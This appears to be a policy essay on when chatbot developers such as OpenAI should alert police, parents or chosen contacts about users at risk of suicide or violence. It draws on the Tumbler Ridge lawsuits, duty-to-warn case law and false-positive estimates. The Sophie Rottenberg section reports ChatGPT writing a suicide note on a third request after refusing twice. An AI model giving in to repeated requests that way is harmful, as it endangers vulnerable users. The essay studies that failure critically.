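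The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits allege that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the shooter's account believed the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia alleges that the company's leaders rejected the recommendation (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). After the attack, OpenAI contacted the police and found that its ban had not ended the shooter's access to ChatGPT, because its system for detecting repeat offenders had missed a second account. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police said after the attack that officers had been to the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized firearms there. The police therefore knew of some danger, but OpenAI had not told them about the conversations.

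The province and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California on 21 September 2026. They want OpenAI to pay public costs such as policing, health care and a replacement school. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), a practitioner's reading of the complaint, lists eight claims. The first applies *Tarasoff* to the failure to notify the police. Another, negligent undertaking, alleges that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and referring threats and then did it carelessly. That claim could matter to every company with an alert policy, because a developer might create a legal duty by promising alerts that the law did not require. The sensible response is to describe the policy accurately and staff it properly, but some legal departments may prefer not to promise alerts at all.

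The province says one phone call to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). It could have, but police would have had to find grounds to act on the conversations and keep the danger under control for the approximately eight months between the ban and the attack. OpenAI had earlier asked the court to send the cases to Canada, arguing that much of the evidence about causation was there, along with the police, school officials and mental health providers (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). It will presumably argue that local institutions had their own chances to intervene.

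On 18 November, OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. They argued that they had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, had argued that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI's lawyers replied that neither the defendants nor ChatGPT were "licensed psychotherapist[s]" under California law.

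That reply is accurate but doesn't settle the question. The 1985 statute limits what psychotherapists owe. It doesn't prevent courts from imposing a duty to protect on others, and the 2018 decision imposed one on a university. Still, a court may hesitate to make a chatbot company liable more easily than a psychiatrist. If it applied the statute's limits to the company, the plaintiffs would have to show a serious threat against someone reasonably identifiable, and the conversations may not contain one. The free-speech defence seems weaker against this claim because the claim concerns what OpenAI's staff failed to do, not what ChatGPT wrote.

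The conversations should soon be easier to judge. According to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026), the province's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to share them. In the December ruling, the judge ordered the records released with most redactions removed. The judge said a central issue was ChatGPT's exchanges with someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health difficulties. If OpenAI knew in June 2025 that she had described herself this way, it could have tried to reach a parent instead of calling the police or staying silent.

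OpenAI is making a similar argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

### Danger to others and danger to oneself

OpenAI's policy treats threats to others differently from self-harm. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published two months after Tumbler Ridge, the company says that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It says a case can qualify even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. For self-harm, the post describes crisis resources for the user, notices to some parents and a planned contact for adults, but doesn't mention calling the police.

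There are good reasons to treat suicide risk differently from threats to others. The intended victim of an attack usually doesn't know it is coming and never agreed to bear the risk, so someone has to break the user's confidence to give the victim a chance to avoid it. A suicidal user already knows about the danger and is still talking to the chatbot, so the developer can respond directly to the person at risk, which the therapist in Tarasoff could not do. The developer can also ask users in advance whom they would want it to contact, but this wouldn't help prevent a shooting because someone planning one would not name a contact to stop it.

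These reasons are weaker when the person can no longer protect himself. Someone in the middle of a suicide attempt, or whose delusions have taken over his judgement, may be unable to use a hotline number however often the chatbot repeats it. A user who wants privacy while unwell may also feel differently after recovering. A policy of never contacting anyone about an adult's suicide risk therefore seems too strict, but the threshold for doing so should be high.

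Some users are dangerous to themselves and to others. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother before he died by suicide, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter also died by suicide. If a company sends violent messages to one team and suicidal messages to another, each team may see only part of a serious case and dismiss it. One reviewer should be able to see both kinds of flag on the same account.

### Laws that require contact with someone else

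The companion-chatbot laws in California and New York require companies to refer at-risk users to help, but not to call a relative or emergency services. SB 53's requirement to report imminent danger within 24 hours applies only to critical safety incidents, which generally exclude violence on the scale of Tumbler Ridge.

Adam's Law goes further for children by requiring a notice to a parent after some cases of death or serious self-harm. This is too late to warn of a first crisis, but a notice after serious self-harm could still protect the child, because people who have harmed themselves are at much higher risk of doing so again. The law does not require a notice when a child has only described a plan, which is when Garcia says an adult should have heard about her son.

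Tumbler Ridge has increased the pressure for a reporting duty. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that such incidents show the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)). British Columbia's attorney general has asked federal ministers to amend Canada's Criminal Code so that people can be held accountable for what AI systems do, according to Sharma. That change would punish failures, but wouldn't by itself define when a company should call the police.

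Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that no US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to guard against harm to children. It wants Congress to require companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors and to publish safety evaluations. Such a duty of care would not explicitly require companies to alert anyone, but a court could decide that a company failed to take a reasonable precaution if it knew a child was in danger, could easily have told a parent, and did not.

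### Children and adults

American courts have been more willing to require a warning when the person at risk is a child. In *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), school counsellors in Maryland heard from other pupils that a 13-year-old girl intended to die by suicide. The counsellors asked her about it, she denied it, and they did not tell her father. She died soon afterwards. Maryland's highest court held that school counsellors must use reasonable means to try to prevent a suicide when they know a child is suicidal, and that this could include warning a parent. The court gave confidentiality little weight because a child's life was at stake.

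Parents don't place their child in a chatbot company's care for the day, as they do with a school. But *Eisel* is persuasive that warning parents imposes little burden. Parents are already legally responsible for their child, they can usually act within minutes, and a child has a weaker claim than an adult to keep a suicide plan from them. OpenAI appears to accept most of this. It says that it may notify a parent with a linked account when its systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress in a teenager, and that it shares only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe. Parents without a linked account get no such notice, and they probably include many of those who know least about what their teenagers do online.

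A legal duty to warn others seems justified when the user is a child and a reviewer has found a serious and current risk. The developer should normally tell a parent, but if the conversation suggests that the parent is part of the danger, it should contact a child-protection service instead. If no parent's account is linked to the child's, the developer should have to make a reasonable effort to find a parent. The law should judge the developer on that effort, because a developer that has only an email address may not succeed.

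The case for a duty to warn is weaker for adults, because they are entitled to make decisions about their own care that their relatives would oppose. Most do not lose that right by talking about suicide. At first, the law should require developers to do only what they control: have a person review the most serious flags, change how the chatbot responds, and offer contact with someone trained. If an adult has already made a choice about contacting a third person, the developer should follow it. Otherwise, the law should allow the developer to call emergency services when death seems imminent, as the 17 permissive states allow therapists to do, and protect developers that call in good faith. It should not yet punish a developer for failing to call, because nobody has shown that reviewers can identify these cases reliably enough.

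### The ethical duty without a legal one

Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge in April 2026 that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as CP24 (2026) reported. Seven months later, his lawyers argued that he and OpenAI had no duty to do so. Both positions can be sincere, even though they sound hypocritical together, because a person can regret not making a call that the law did not require. Most people would likewise feel obliged to pull a drowning stranger from a pond even where no law requires it.

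A developer's ethical duty to warn can go further than its legal duty. A legal rule has to work for every company, including careless ones, and a jury would apply it after a death, when the warning signs look much clearer than they did at the time. Neither problem arises when a company is deciding whether to warn someone about one user tonight. The company may be the only party that knows about the risk, sending an alert may take little effort, and its own product may have made the danger worse. The last is the strongest reason to act. If a reviewer finds that ChatGPT has spent weeks discouraging a man from talking to his family, OpenAI has a greater responsibility to help him than a bystander would.

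A reviewer who believes that someone will probably die tonight should be able to get emergency help without first obtaining a legal opinion that the company would be liable for staying silent. If the reviewer recommends an alert and a more senior person refuses, the senior person should record the reason at the time. If OpenAI had published such a record for June 2025, the families in Tumbler Ridge would not have needed a federal lawsuit to learn why nobody called.

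## Running an alert system for users at risk

A reviewer can call for help only if they see a worrying conversation in time and the company knows whom to call. First, a classifier has to detect the danger, and the chatbot should normally tell the user what may happen next. A trained reviewer then reads the conversation and decides whether to alert someone, and whom. The alert has to include enough information for the recipient to act, and someone should check afterwards whether the recipient reached the user.

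In early 2025, OpenAI's investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Adam Raine died that April. Even if a classifier scored his messages, nobody seems to have had the job of acting on the scores.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

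OpenAI announced Trusted Contact, its optional alert system for adults, on 7 May 2026 in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), more than eight months after first raising the idea. A user names one other adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If the person declines or doesn't answer, the feature stays off until the user finds someone else. It works only on personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, so a student who uses ChatGPT through a university workspace isn't covered there.

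Automated monitoring then looks for conversations that suggest a serious safety concern. In May, OpenAI described the trigger as talk of self-harm, but its current help page mentions only suicide. If the new wording reflects a change in practice, someone who self-injures without wanting to die may no longer trigger an alert.

When the system flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify their contact, and suggests ways to reach out to that person first. OpenAI promises that no conversation goes to human review under this process unless the user has received the notice. This is a good rule because it is honest, and a user who reaches out has done what the alert was meant to achieve. But it also warns a user who doesn't want to be found. Users can remove their contact at any time, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether doing so cancels an alert that a reviewer is already considering.

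A small, specially trained team reads the conversation next, and the contact hears nothing unless a reviewer judges the concern serious. OpenAI aims to finish these reviews in under an hour but hasn't published how often it succeeds. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* gives some reason for doubt, describing a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. Even an hour is too slow for someone in immediate danger, and OpenAI tells users that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service.

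The alert goes out by email, text message, WhatsApp or in-app notification. It gives the user's name and the general reason, and asks the contact to check in, but contains no transcript. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend* reported that the message at launch began by mentioning "a difficult time" and gave the reason only when the contact opened the details. OpenAI's current sample mentions suicide in its first sentence. The newer wording is probably better, because a busy friend could put off replying to a vague message. But it carries more risk if it appears on a locked phone where other people can see it.

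Leaving out the transcript protects the user's privacy, but the contact can't tell whether the user plans to hurt themselves tonight or only mentioned having a bad month. A reviewer could indicate the urgency with one of a few fixed phrases, such as "please try to reach them now" or "please check in today", without revealing anything the user wrote.

OpenAI relies on the contact to follow up with the user. *Being someone's trusted contact* advises asking plainly about suicide, trying another route or another trusted person if the user doesn't answer, and calling emergency services if the danger seems immediate. The advice is sensible, but OpenAI describes no way for the contact to report back. If the contact is asleep or on a flight, the company may never learn that nobody read the message. With buttons for "I've reached them" and "I can't reach them", a reviewer would know when to try again.

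Many users may not know that Trusted Contact exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), Rhitu Chatterjee and a colleague tested what ChatGPT tells people about it. ChatGPT didn't mention it to a newly created account. When they asked directly, the chatbot at first replied that they might be thinking of another app. The feature also didn't work in voice mode, though OpenAI was working on that. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest Trusted Contact to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts.

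Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity, held focus groups with people who had been suicidal. They wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. OpenAI could offer this choice earlier, when someone opens an account, much as a doctor's receptionist asks for an emergency contact.

### Alerts to parents

Alerts to parents with linked accounts began earlier, in September 2025. They can arrive by email, text message, push notification or all three, and like Trusted Contact alerts, they don't include the conversation. OpenAI added eating disorders to the reasons for sending an alert in August 2026.

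The most detailed outside test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Testers from Common Sense Media's research arm posed as teenagers on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and talked openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert. Fowler's *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (2026), the institute's account of the same work, reports that some of these conversations lasted up to an hour. The testers did receive four alerts on other accounts, all of which already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

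OpenAI disputed the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). It also disclosed that alerts can take several hours to become active on a newly linked account. That delay could explain some of the missing alerts, but Fowler reports failures well after that period. The figure of two alerts in 450 prompts is of limited use, since one conversation contains many prompts and should produce at most one alert. The result for new accounts, no alerts in a dozen or so attempts, is stronger evidence. By the rule of three, it suggests that the true alert rate was probably below about a quarter.

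OpenAI could tell from its logs whether the classifier missed these conversations or a reviewer dismissed them, perhaps because they looked staged, but outsiders can't. If alerts depend on a long history, the system is weakest when a child first discloses something, which is also when the parent is likely to know least. In the tests, accounts registered to adults also never switched to the teenage version, even after testers wrote that they were 13, so no parent could have received an alert.

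### What other companies do

Meta comes closest to OpenAI's approach. In February 2026, it said Instagram would notify parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searched for terms related to suicide or self-harm, and that it was preparing similar alerts for conversations with its AI. A search is a much less precise sign of risk than a conversation, but it is easier to explain to a parent.

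Google and Anthropic have announced measures that direct users to help, but neither announcement included contacting anyone else. Google's April 2026 changes to Gemini mainly gave users a quicker route to a hotline. Anthropic, which restricts Claude to adults, said in December 2025 that a classifier on its app triggers a banner with local crisis services when a conversation suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. Character.AI began sending parents a weekly email in 2025 with the time their child spent on the app and the characters the child talked to most. Such an email might have told Megan Garcia how many hours her son was spending there, but not that he had mentioned suicide.

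A company that shows only a banner avoids nearly all the harm of a mistaken alert, but it has no further way to help if the user ignores the banner.

### How false positives add up

Suicide risk is rare among users as a whole, so even an accurate classifier can produce more false positives than true positives. The calculation below starts from OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The other figures are illustrative.

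Among a million users, 1,500 would be at risk. A classifier that detects 90 per cent of them flags 1,350 and misses 150. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 998,500 users, it adds 9,985 false positives. Only 12 per cent of the 11,335 flagged users are then at risk, a share called the positive predictive value. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the classifier flags about 2,350 users, of whom 57 per cent are at risk.

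The table applies these rates to 800 million weekly users, assuming each reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and works 40 hours a week. The second-to-last row shows a higher threshold, which detects half the people at risk and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of the others. The last row shows an opt-in system that 5 per cent of users have joined.

| System | Flags a week | Share that are real | Full-time reviewers | People at risk but not flagged |
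|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users, 1% false positives | 9.1 million | 12% | 18,900 | 120,000 |
| All users, 0.1% false positives | 1.9 million | 57% | 3,900 | 120,000 |
| All users, higher threshold | 680,000 | 88% | 1,400 | 600,000 |
| Opt-in, 0.1% false positives | 94,000 | 57% | 200 | 1.15 million |

These staffing figures are underestimates because they leave out breaks, training and the extra staff needed to keep reviews under an hour overnight. ChatGPT has also grown. The Youth AI Safety Institute cites OpenAI's claim of more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, which would raise the number of reviewers needed from 3,900 to about 4,900.

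An opt-in system is affordable almost entirely because it leaves people out. In the example, it covers only 60,000 of the 1.2 million people at risk. The real proportion could be even lower if people at risk are less willing than other users to name a contact. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others. That belief may well stop them from naming a friend as a contact.

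Human review makes the alerts that recipients get more reliable. If reviewers passed on nine in ten real cases and one in ten false ones, about 92 per cent of alerts would concern someone who had shown explicit signs of risk, assuming the classifier had a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, only 55 per cent would. Reviewers therefore can't fully make up for a poor classifier, and they also have to read a user's private conversation each time they rule out a false positive.

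"Real" here also means only that someone has shown signs of planning or intent. At the general American rate, fewer than three people in a million die by suicide in any week. Even if all of them were among the 1,500 people at risk, more than 99 per cent of that group would survive the week. An alert system that finds people who need help therefore can't identify which of them are about to die.

### What earlier prediction systems achieved

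Medical researchers face the same limit, even with much better records. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models and found that they separated higher-risk groups from lower-risk ones well. But in most models that predicted deaths, no more than one in a hundred flagged people died by suicide.

A weak prediction can still be useful if the response is gentle. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses medical records to identify the 0.1 per cent of its patients at highest risk, and asks their clinicians to contact them and review their care. McCarthy and colleagues (2021) found that patients in this programme, known as REACH VET, attended more appointments and had slightly fewer recorded suicide attempts, but did not find a fall in deaths. A clinician's phone call does little harm to someone who isn't at risk, while a police visit to their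 home can do more.

Facebook built the closest precedent for a chatbot alert system. From 2017 it used classifiers to find posts and live videos that suggested suicidal intent, and sent them to trained reviewers, who could show the user support options or contact emergency services. *Under the hood: Suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018), by the company's engineers, reports that friends' comments, such as "Are you ok?", helped to separate serious posts from jokes. A private chatbot conversation has no such comments, so a chatbot developer lacks one of Facebook's best clues, though it may have months of the user's own messages.

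Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in November 2018 that the programme had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. This shows that a large platform can run such a system around the world, although Facebook left out the European Union because of privacy law. But the company never published how many of those people were in danger, how many calls were mistaken or what happened afterwards, so after nearly a decade other developers have learned very little from the programme about whether these interventions save lives. Barnett and Torous (2019) criticised this secrecy in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* and argued that Facebook was in effect doing medical research without the usual oversight.

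### Whether contact from friends and family helps

OpenAI justifies Trusted Contact by pointing out that social connection protects against suicide. Research supports that general claim, but it doesn't show that a text message to a friend has the same effect.

The most similar experiment had encouraging results. American researchers recruited 448 teenagers hospitalized for suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt, and asked half of them to name several caring adults. The researchers trained those adults and phoned them weekly for three months. The early results were modest, with no clear effect on suicide attempts. But when King and colleagues (2019) checked death records 11 to 14 years later, they found two deaths in the supported group and 13 in the comparison group. The numbers are small and include deaths from causes other than suicide, and the trial was not designed to measure deaths.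 The adults also received far more preparation than a link to a help page. Still, OpenAI could easily copy two parts of the design by allowing more than one contact and by training contacts when they accept the role instead of when an alert arrives.

Studies of contact from professionals have found mixed effects on suicide. Motto and Bostrom (2001) found that, among former psychiatric patients who had refused further treatment, those who received occasional caring letters had fewer suicides over two years than those who didn't. Milner and colleagues (2015) pooled trials of letters, postcards and phone calls and found no significant effect on suicide deaths.

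An alert can also go to the wrong person. In 2014 Samaritans, a British crisis charity, released an app called Radar that scanned the tweets of people its users followed and emailed the user when a tweet suggested distress. The people it scanned had not agreed to this, and critics pointed out that a stalker could use the app to learn when a victim was most vulnerable. Samaritans suspended it after nine days. OpenAI avoided that mistake by letting the person at risk choose who receives the alert.

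### When to call the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, "to respect people's privacy". Three weeks later, Sam Altman announced an exception for minors. The company would contact the authorities if a suicidal teenager faced imminent harm and it couldn't reach the parents. OpenAI has since changed its rules on threats to other people, especially after Tumbler Ridge, but it does not appear to have announced a similar change for suicidal adults.

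Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and gave no breakdown. The announcement was about violence, so most of the referrals probably were too. Even if every referral had concerned a suicidal user, OpenAI would have made only about 15 a week, while more than a million people a week show signs of risk.

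A welfare check can save someone who has already begun an attempt or can no longer ask for help. Crisis lines try to avoid involving the police, but sometimes they have to. Gould and colleagues (2016) studied 491 calls to the American suicide lifeline from people at imminent risk. Counsellors persuaded most callers to cooperate in staying safe, but in about a quarter of the calls they sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation. If trained counsellors talking to the person need this option, a chatbot company probably does too.

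Police welfare checks carry serious dangers, particularly in the United States. About a fifth of the people in the Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings had shown signs of mental illness. Most welfare checks end without violence, but the risk of a single visit can't be calculated because nobody counts them all. Officers may also take someone to hospital by force, or go to an old address. In England, many police forces now attend welfare calls only when there is an immediate risk to life or of serious harm, so a company can't assume that anyone will go.

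Fear of a police visit can also keep people from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. About 70 per cent mentioned practical consequences outside therapy, above all being sent to hospital against their will. If users believe that ChatGPT calls the police, some will stop telling it the truth.

The police should be the last resort for an adult, called when a reviewer believes that death is imminent, the user has stopped responding or refuses help, and none of the user's contacts can get there in time. A reviewer in San Francisco also shouldn't have to find the right police station for a user in Ohio. The company could pay crisis centres to handle these cases, since their staff can try to talk to the user first, and they know whether the area has a mental health team that responds without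 police.

### Hard cases

**An abusive parent.** A parental alert goes to whoever linked the account, and that person may be the reason the child is in distress. Reviewers should look for signs of abuse before sending an alert, and contact a child-protection service instead if they find them. A short conversation may contain no such signs, so it would help to ask the teenager whether it is safe to tell this parent. In an emergency, an objection alone shouldn't block the alert, because some teenagers will object only out of embarrassment. OpenAI promises adults a notice before review, but its April 2026 description of parental alerts mentions no equivalent for teenagers. A grandmother or a teacher would often be a safer recipient, and the teenagers in King's trial had this choice. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was exploring a trusted contact for teenagers, with parental oversight, but the feature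 is still only for adults.

A novelist may spend weeks writing a suicidal narrator, and a reviewer who sees one chapter could easily mistake it for the user's own thoughts. Notifying the user before review helps here too, because the user can explain. But a suicidal user can give the same explanation, so the reviewer should check whether details from the user's own life appear in the story, or whether the user has disclosed danger outside it. If doubt remains, who receives the alert matters more than how the reviewer classifies the case. A novelist's sister can clear up a mistaken alert in one awkward phone call, but a mistaken police visit could be traumatic, so sending police requires much stronger evidence.

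Trusted Contact does not help users who have nobody to name, and they may be at greater risk than most. OpenAI ties human review under this process to the notice about a contact, so these users' conversations may never reach a reviewer. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, suggested to NPR that a trained human could join the conversation. In the United States, ChatGPT's 67.7 million weekly users in 2025 would have included about 100,000 people a week who showed signs of risk. If one in ten accepted an offer to talk to a trained human, crisis services would have to take some 10,000 extra conversations a week. That seems achievable if OpenAI pays for the staff, but it would overload a service that had no warning.

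### Sophie Rottenberg

In the autumn of 2024, Sophie Rottenberg moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, and her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a therapist. NPR reports that her parents knew she had had suicidal thoughts, but her therapist did not. She was describing the worst of her distress to ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist called Harry, using a prompt she found on Reddit. Her best friend discovered the conversations, which run to nearly 1,800 pages, months after Rottenberg's death in February 2025.

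ChatGPT gave Rottenberg the number of the suicide lifeline and advised her to seek professional support. It refused twice to write a suicide note, then wrote one when she asked a third time. Whiteside, who read the log, found that ChatGPT never explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. Any reasonable classifier should have flagged the repeated request for a suicide note, and a reviewer would have needed very little context to see the danger.

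Trusted Contact didn't exist at the time, and it might have failed her even if it had, because she would have had to switch it on while hiding her condition from the people she was likely to name. The best time to offer it was probably the autumn, when she wanted to get better and was asking Harry for a morning routine. A user asking ChatGPT to play a therapist is a good reason to offer the feature, and ChatGPT could do so in the same reply. If she had declined, ChatGPT could have helped her write a few honest sentences to her therapist without sending an alert or breaking her confidence.

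Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have shown more of her distress to other people and might still be alive. No one can verify that. But an adult with a family, a therapist and a hotline number can evidently still tell only a chatbot how bad things are, so a developer shouldn't treat other support as a reason to do nothing.

### What a company should publish

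NPR asked OpenAI how many people had signed up for Trusted Contact and how often it was used. The company replied only that it had seen "good adoption". OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. According to Bot Mutiny, the report will include anonymised examples and data on how OpenAI detects and responds to safety problems. The report should cover self-harm alerts as fully as it covers violence.

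The number of alerts means little without counts from the steps before it. A company should publish how many users have an active contact or a linked parent, how many conversations the classifier flagged, how many a person reviewed, and how many alerts went to contacts, parents, crisis services and police. OpenAI already publishes similar counts on other subjects. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, and its reports on government requests for user data count the requests it received separately from those in which it disclosed data.

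The company should measure review times from the user's message to the delivery of the alert, because a quick review doesn't help if the conversation first waited in a queue for five hours. An average would not show the worst delays, so the company should report the median, the time within which it finished 95 per cent of reviews, and separate figures for nights and weekends.

Missed cases are harder to count than false positives because nobody reports an alert that wasn't sent. To identify false positives, the company can ask the user and the contact afterwards whether the alert was justified. To estimate missed cases, clinicians would have to grade a random sample of conversations that the classifier did not flag, and another of those that reviewers dismissed. The company should also disclose, without identifying anyone, every known case in which it decided against an alert and the user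 then died or was seriously hurt.

Outcome data matter most, but no developer has published any. A company could report how often the contact reached the user within a day, whether the user accepted help, and whether the user later thought the alert had done good or harm. After police visits, it should record injuries, arrests and forced hospital stays. It could also test the feature without withholding it from anyone, by showing a prominent invitation to name a contact to a randomly chosen group of users. Some months later, it could compare their answers to a voluntary survey with those of users who weren't shown the invitation.

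Researchers need to read the conversations of users who have died to learn from their deaths. Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that Reiley called on OpenAI in October 2026 to give researchers access to these chats. Altman had refused to do this without the users' consent, and said of suicide in general that "experts also aren't sure what to do". He is right about the uncertainty, but withholding the chats makes it harder to reduce. OpenAI could ask for consent while users are alive. The screen where users name a trusted contact could also ask whether researchers may study their conversations after they die, with names removed, and let them change their answer at any time.
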